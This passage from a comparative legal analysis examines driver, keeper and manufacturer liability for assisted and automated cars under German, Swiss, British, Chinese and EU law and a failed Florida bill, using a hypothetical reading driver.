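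According to the Bundestag's research service, in *Autonomes Fahren – Rechtslage und Markteinführung in Deutschland* (2026), an injured motorcyclist can claim compensation from the car's keeper, usually its owner, who is liable without fault, even for a technical failure. German law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but drivers can avoid liability by proving that they took proper care. The car must record when the system was on and whether it requested a takeover, which should help a driver who was reading when the law allowed it.

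The keeper's insurer pays first. The research service reports that insurers' claims against the maker often fail because insurers struggle to prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the car's data. The final cost may therefore stay with the keeper's insurer more often than the law suggests.

The duties have not changed since 2017. The government's amendment, introduced as the *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), only replaces the term "highly or fully automated" with "automated." The new wording seems to have taken effect on July 1, 2026, the date that *Neue Verjährungsfrist für Bußgeldbescheide ab 1. Juli 2026* (Pappelbaum, 2026) gives for another part of the same law.

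### Switzerland

Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving took effect on March 1, 2025. Under Article 23, drivers on divided highways may let go of the wheel and do not have to monitor the car and traffic constantly. They must take over in much the same two situations as in Germany.

The Swiss rules are stricter about what drivers may do in the meantime, because they prohibit any activity that could delay a takeover. Lüthi (2025), in *Automatisiertes Fahren*, a guide from the Swiss Council for Accident Prevention, concludes that drivers may not hold anything in their hands, which rules out reading a newspaper, texting or working on a laptop.

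The ordinance does not list permitted activities, and the official documents are inconsistent about what drivers may do. When the government sent the underlying law to parliament, it gave smartphone use as an example of what a driver might do. In its later notes on the ordinance, it wrote that drivers cannot pick up objects, since they would have to put them down before taking the wheel. Lüthi expects the courts to settle the matter.

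If the reader in the scenario was holding a book, they probably broke the ordinance. But the book did not cause the crash, because there was no takeover request and so the book could not have delayed a takeover. A court could punish the reader for holding the book and still acquit them over the crash, much as the court in 2017 treated the Tesla driver's phone use as a separate offense. If the text was on the car's own screen, the reader's hands were free and there may have been no offense.

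### Britain

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on May 20, 2024, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while an authorized feature is engaged, if they are in a position to control the car but are not controlling it. Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offense "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven."

This immunity lasts until a transition demand, the British term for a takeover request, expires. Section 7 defines a transition demand as a demand that the user "assume control of the vehicle by the end of a period of time." A user who responds a second too late loses the immunity, but prosecutors would still have to prove an offense.

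According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm SHMA, every authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for the way the car drives and will be named in a public register. The user keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is roadworthy, as PACTS (2024), a British road-safety council, notes.

The reader in the scenario would commit no driving offense in Britain, even if they had looked up, seen the mattress and done nothing. But *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the relevant part of the Act, excludes "the condition or qualifications of the driver" from the immunity. Prosecutors could still charge a user who was drunk or had no license, so the immunity would not have helped the man in Uppsala.

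The Act also protects people who take control at the last moment. If the car caused the problem while it was driving, the user remains immune unless their own driving afterward fell below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. If a user looked up half a second before the impact and swerved badly, the court would have to ask what a careful driver could have done in that time. The British Act thus deals directly with the situation in which a driver is most likely to become one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

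The Act gives immunity only from prosecution. A separate 2018 statute requires the insurer to compensate the victim of a self-driving car accident and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible.

British drivers cannot rely on all of this yet. The section that defines a user-in-charge was not in force when the Act passed, and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

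| What happened | Germany | Switzerland | Britain, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, and nothing a reader would notice | Probably not at fault | Probably not at fault for the crash, but may not hold a book | Immune |
| No request, but the user saw the hazard | Had to take over | Had to take over | Immune |
| No request, but the car was braking and steering wildly | Probably had to take over | Had to take over | Immune |
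| The car made a request and the user ignored it | Had to take over | Had to take over | Loses immunity when the time runs out |

### What counts as obvious

Critics of the German and Swiss rules can object that requiring drivers to take over when the need is "obvious" brings back the duty to watch the road. Drivers cannot be sure that nothing obvious is happening unless they look up, and after a crash almost any hazard may seem obvious to a judge.

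The Swiss government's notes answer this fairly well. According to Lüthi, they count only circumstances that people can notice without paying attention to the road, such as abrupt braking and steering or a sudden downpour. But Lüthi also advises drivers to keep an eye on the traffic because they may have to take over at any time. If a judge treated that advice as the legal standard, the judge could convict the driver who was reading for missing the mattress, and the new rule would then differ little from the one the Swiss court applied in 2017.

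Britain avoids this problem by making the user's duty depend only on the transition demand. But this means a user who sees the car heading for a cyclist has no duty under driving law to brake unless the car has issued a demand. Most people would brake anyway, but a criminal law that excuses those who don't is hard to defend.

Legislators could require users to act on dangers they recognize, without holding them responsible for dangers they should have recognized but did not. That would protect a user who was reading and never looked up. Prosecutors would often find it hard to prove what a user had seen, though an eye-tracking camera might help.

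### China

China is preparing for conditional automation while its courts remain strict about assistance systems. In December 2025 the industry ministry permitted two Level 3 models to begin trial operations. On February 12, 2026, it released draft mandatory safety standards for automated driving, planned to take effect on July 1, 2027. The guiding case on the drunk driver who slept in the passenger seat came out the next day. These dates come from an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026).

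The two policies are compatible, because Wang's car had only an assistance system. But Caixin Global describes the ruling more broadly, as leaving human drivers primarily responsible until cars are fully autonomous. On that reading, even the user of a permitted Level 3 car would be responsible for hitting the mattress.

A safety standard governs how a car must perform, so it cannot settle who is at fault when the car performs badly. A senior traffic police official said in August 2024 that the government was revising the Road Traffic Safety Law, partly to clarify liability for autonomous vehicles. Without a rule on liability, the reader in the scenario would have little to rely on in court.

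In August 2025 China also acted against one cause of over-reliance by banning carmakers from using terms such as "advanced smart driving," or any language that implies a car is fully autonomous. The rule helps people who drive with assistance systems, but only before they buy the car.

### Drivers who still have to watch

The German, Swiss and British laws do not help most drivers in the cases described earlier, who were using assistance systems. The German government said so explicitly in 2021. Assistance systems do not meet the technical conditions under which drivers may turn away from the road, so courts can still treat doing so as negligence.

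Legislators had a good reason to draw the line there, since letting drivers read while using a Level 2 system would endanger other people. But this rule leaves drivers with the same duty no matter how much an assistance system improves.

Few drivers have bought a car with a Level 3 system. Germany's vehicle authority has approved two, which the research service describes. BMW's worked at up to 60 kilometers per hour. Mercedes-Benz's worked at up to 95, but only in the right-hand lane of a highway behind another vehicle. Each cost about €6,000 extra. In early 2026 both companies said they were dropping Level 3 from these models because of high costs and low demand, and both turned to Level 2 instead.

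This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that buyers would pay for a car they could lawfully trust. But it is weak evidence of how much buyers value that right, because these systems offered so little of it. A driver might pay nothing for permission to read in a traffic jam and a great deal for permission to read all the way from Munich to Hamburg. The press reports also do not mention liability as a reason. Still, a maker that returns to Level 2 gives the duty to watch back to its customers, whether or not it intended to.

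### Two European laws

The EU's AI Act regulates how people oversee high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires makers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

Article 14 does not protect an overseer who makes a mistake. A radiologist who adopts a machine's wrong reading is as exposed to a negligence claim as before. But the article may help the radiologist show that the maker was also at fault, for instance if the software gave no practical way to check its answer.

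Article 14 affects cars only indirectly. The research service writes that the Act classes autonomous driving systems as high-risk, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. The European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes those rules.

As enacted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, and August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

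The new Product Liability Directive will probably matter more to drivers. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It defines software as a product, ending what the research service calls a long dispute among German lawyers. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive eases this burden when a system is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult.

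These rules apply at every level of automation, including assistance systems. If a defect and a driver's negligence together injure a bystander, the driver's negligence does not reduce what the maker owes the bystander. The older directive had the same rule. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed 33 percent of the victims' losses, plus punitive damages. In an EU country, the victims could have claimed all their losses from Tesla if they had proved a defect, and Tesla would have had to pursue McGee for his share.

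Drivers who sue over their own injuries will do less well, because a court can still reduce their damages for their own carelessness. They may benefit indirectly, because an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim against the maker. Easier proof should help German insurers win these claims, which they now often lose. The earlier worked example suggests that even a modest rise in successful claims could affect designs.

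The change will be gradual, because cars already on the market stay under the old rules. It also will not apply in England, where it is still unclear whether the 1987 statute covers software.

### Florida's attempt to protect makers

Five months after the Miami verdict, a Florida state senator, Tom Leek, filed a bill that would have moved responsibility in the other direction. Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) covered systems at Level 2 and above. It would have freed makers from liability for a system's design, warnings or performance unless the plaintiff proved one of four things by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than civil claimants normally face:

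- The harm arose directly from a known manufacturing defect in a hardware component.
- The system broke a federal safety standard for such systems.
- The system was operating outside its intended conditions, but this exception did not apply to Level 1 or 2 cars.
- The maker committed fraud or intentionally concealed a known and unreasonably dangerous defect.

The victims in Miami would probably have lost under this bill. It restricted both claims that went to the jury, and the third exception, which excluded Level 2 cars, would not have helped with their complaint about where McGee could use Autopilot. They might have argued that Tesla concealed a defect, but in 2017 the NTSB had publicly recommended limits on where such systems could operate.

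The Florida bill's stated aim was to promote innovation and provide "reasonable certainty in the allocation of liability." Certainty helps a maker decide whether to sell a new system, but the British Act provides it too, by naming a company that answers for the driving when the user does not. The Florida bill offered drivers no new protection, so they would have kept their duty to supervise while makers lost most of their financial reason to help them.

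The Florida bill died in the Senate's Judiciary Committee on March 13. If it had passed, it would have applied from July 1, 2026, and the claim that the law places nearly the whole loss on the user would have been much closer to the truth for Florida crashes involving assistance systems. Leek may become Senate president after the 2030 election, 凤凰网 reported, which would put him in a good position to revive the bill.
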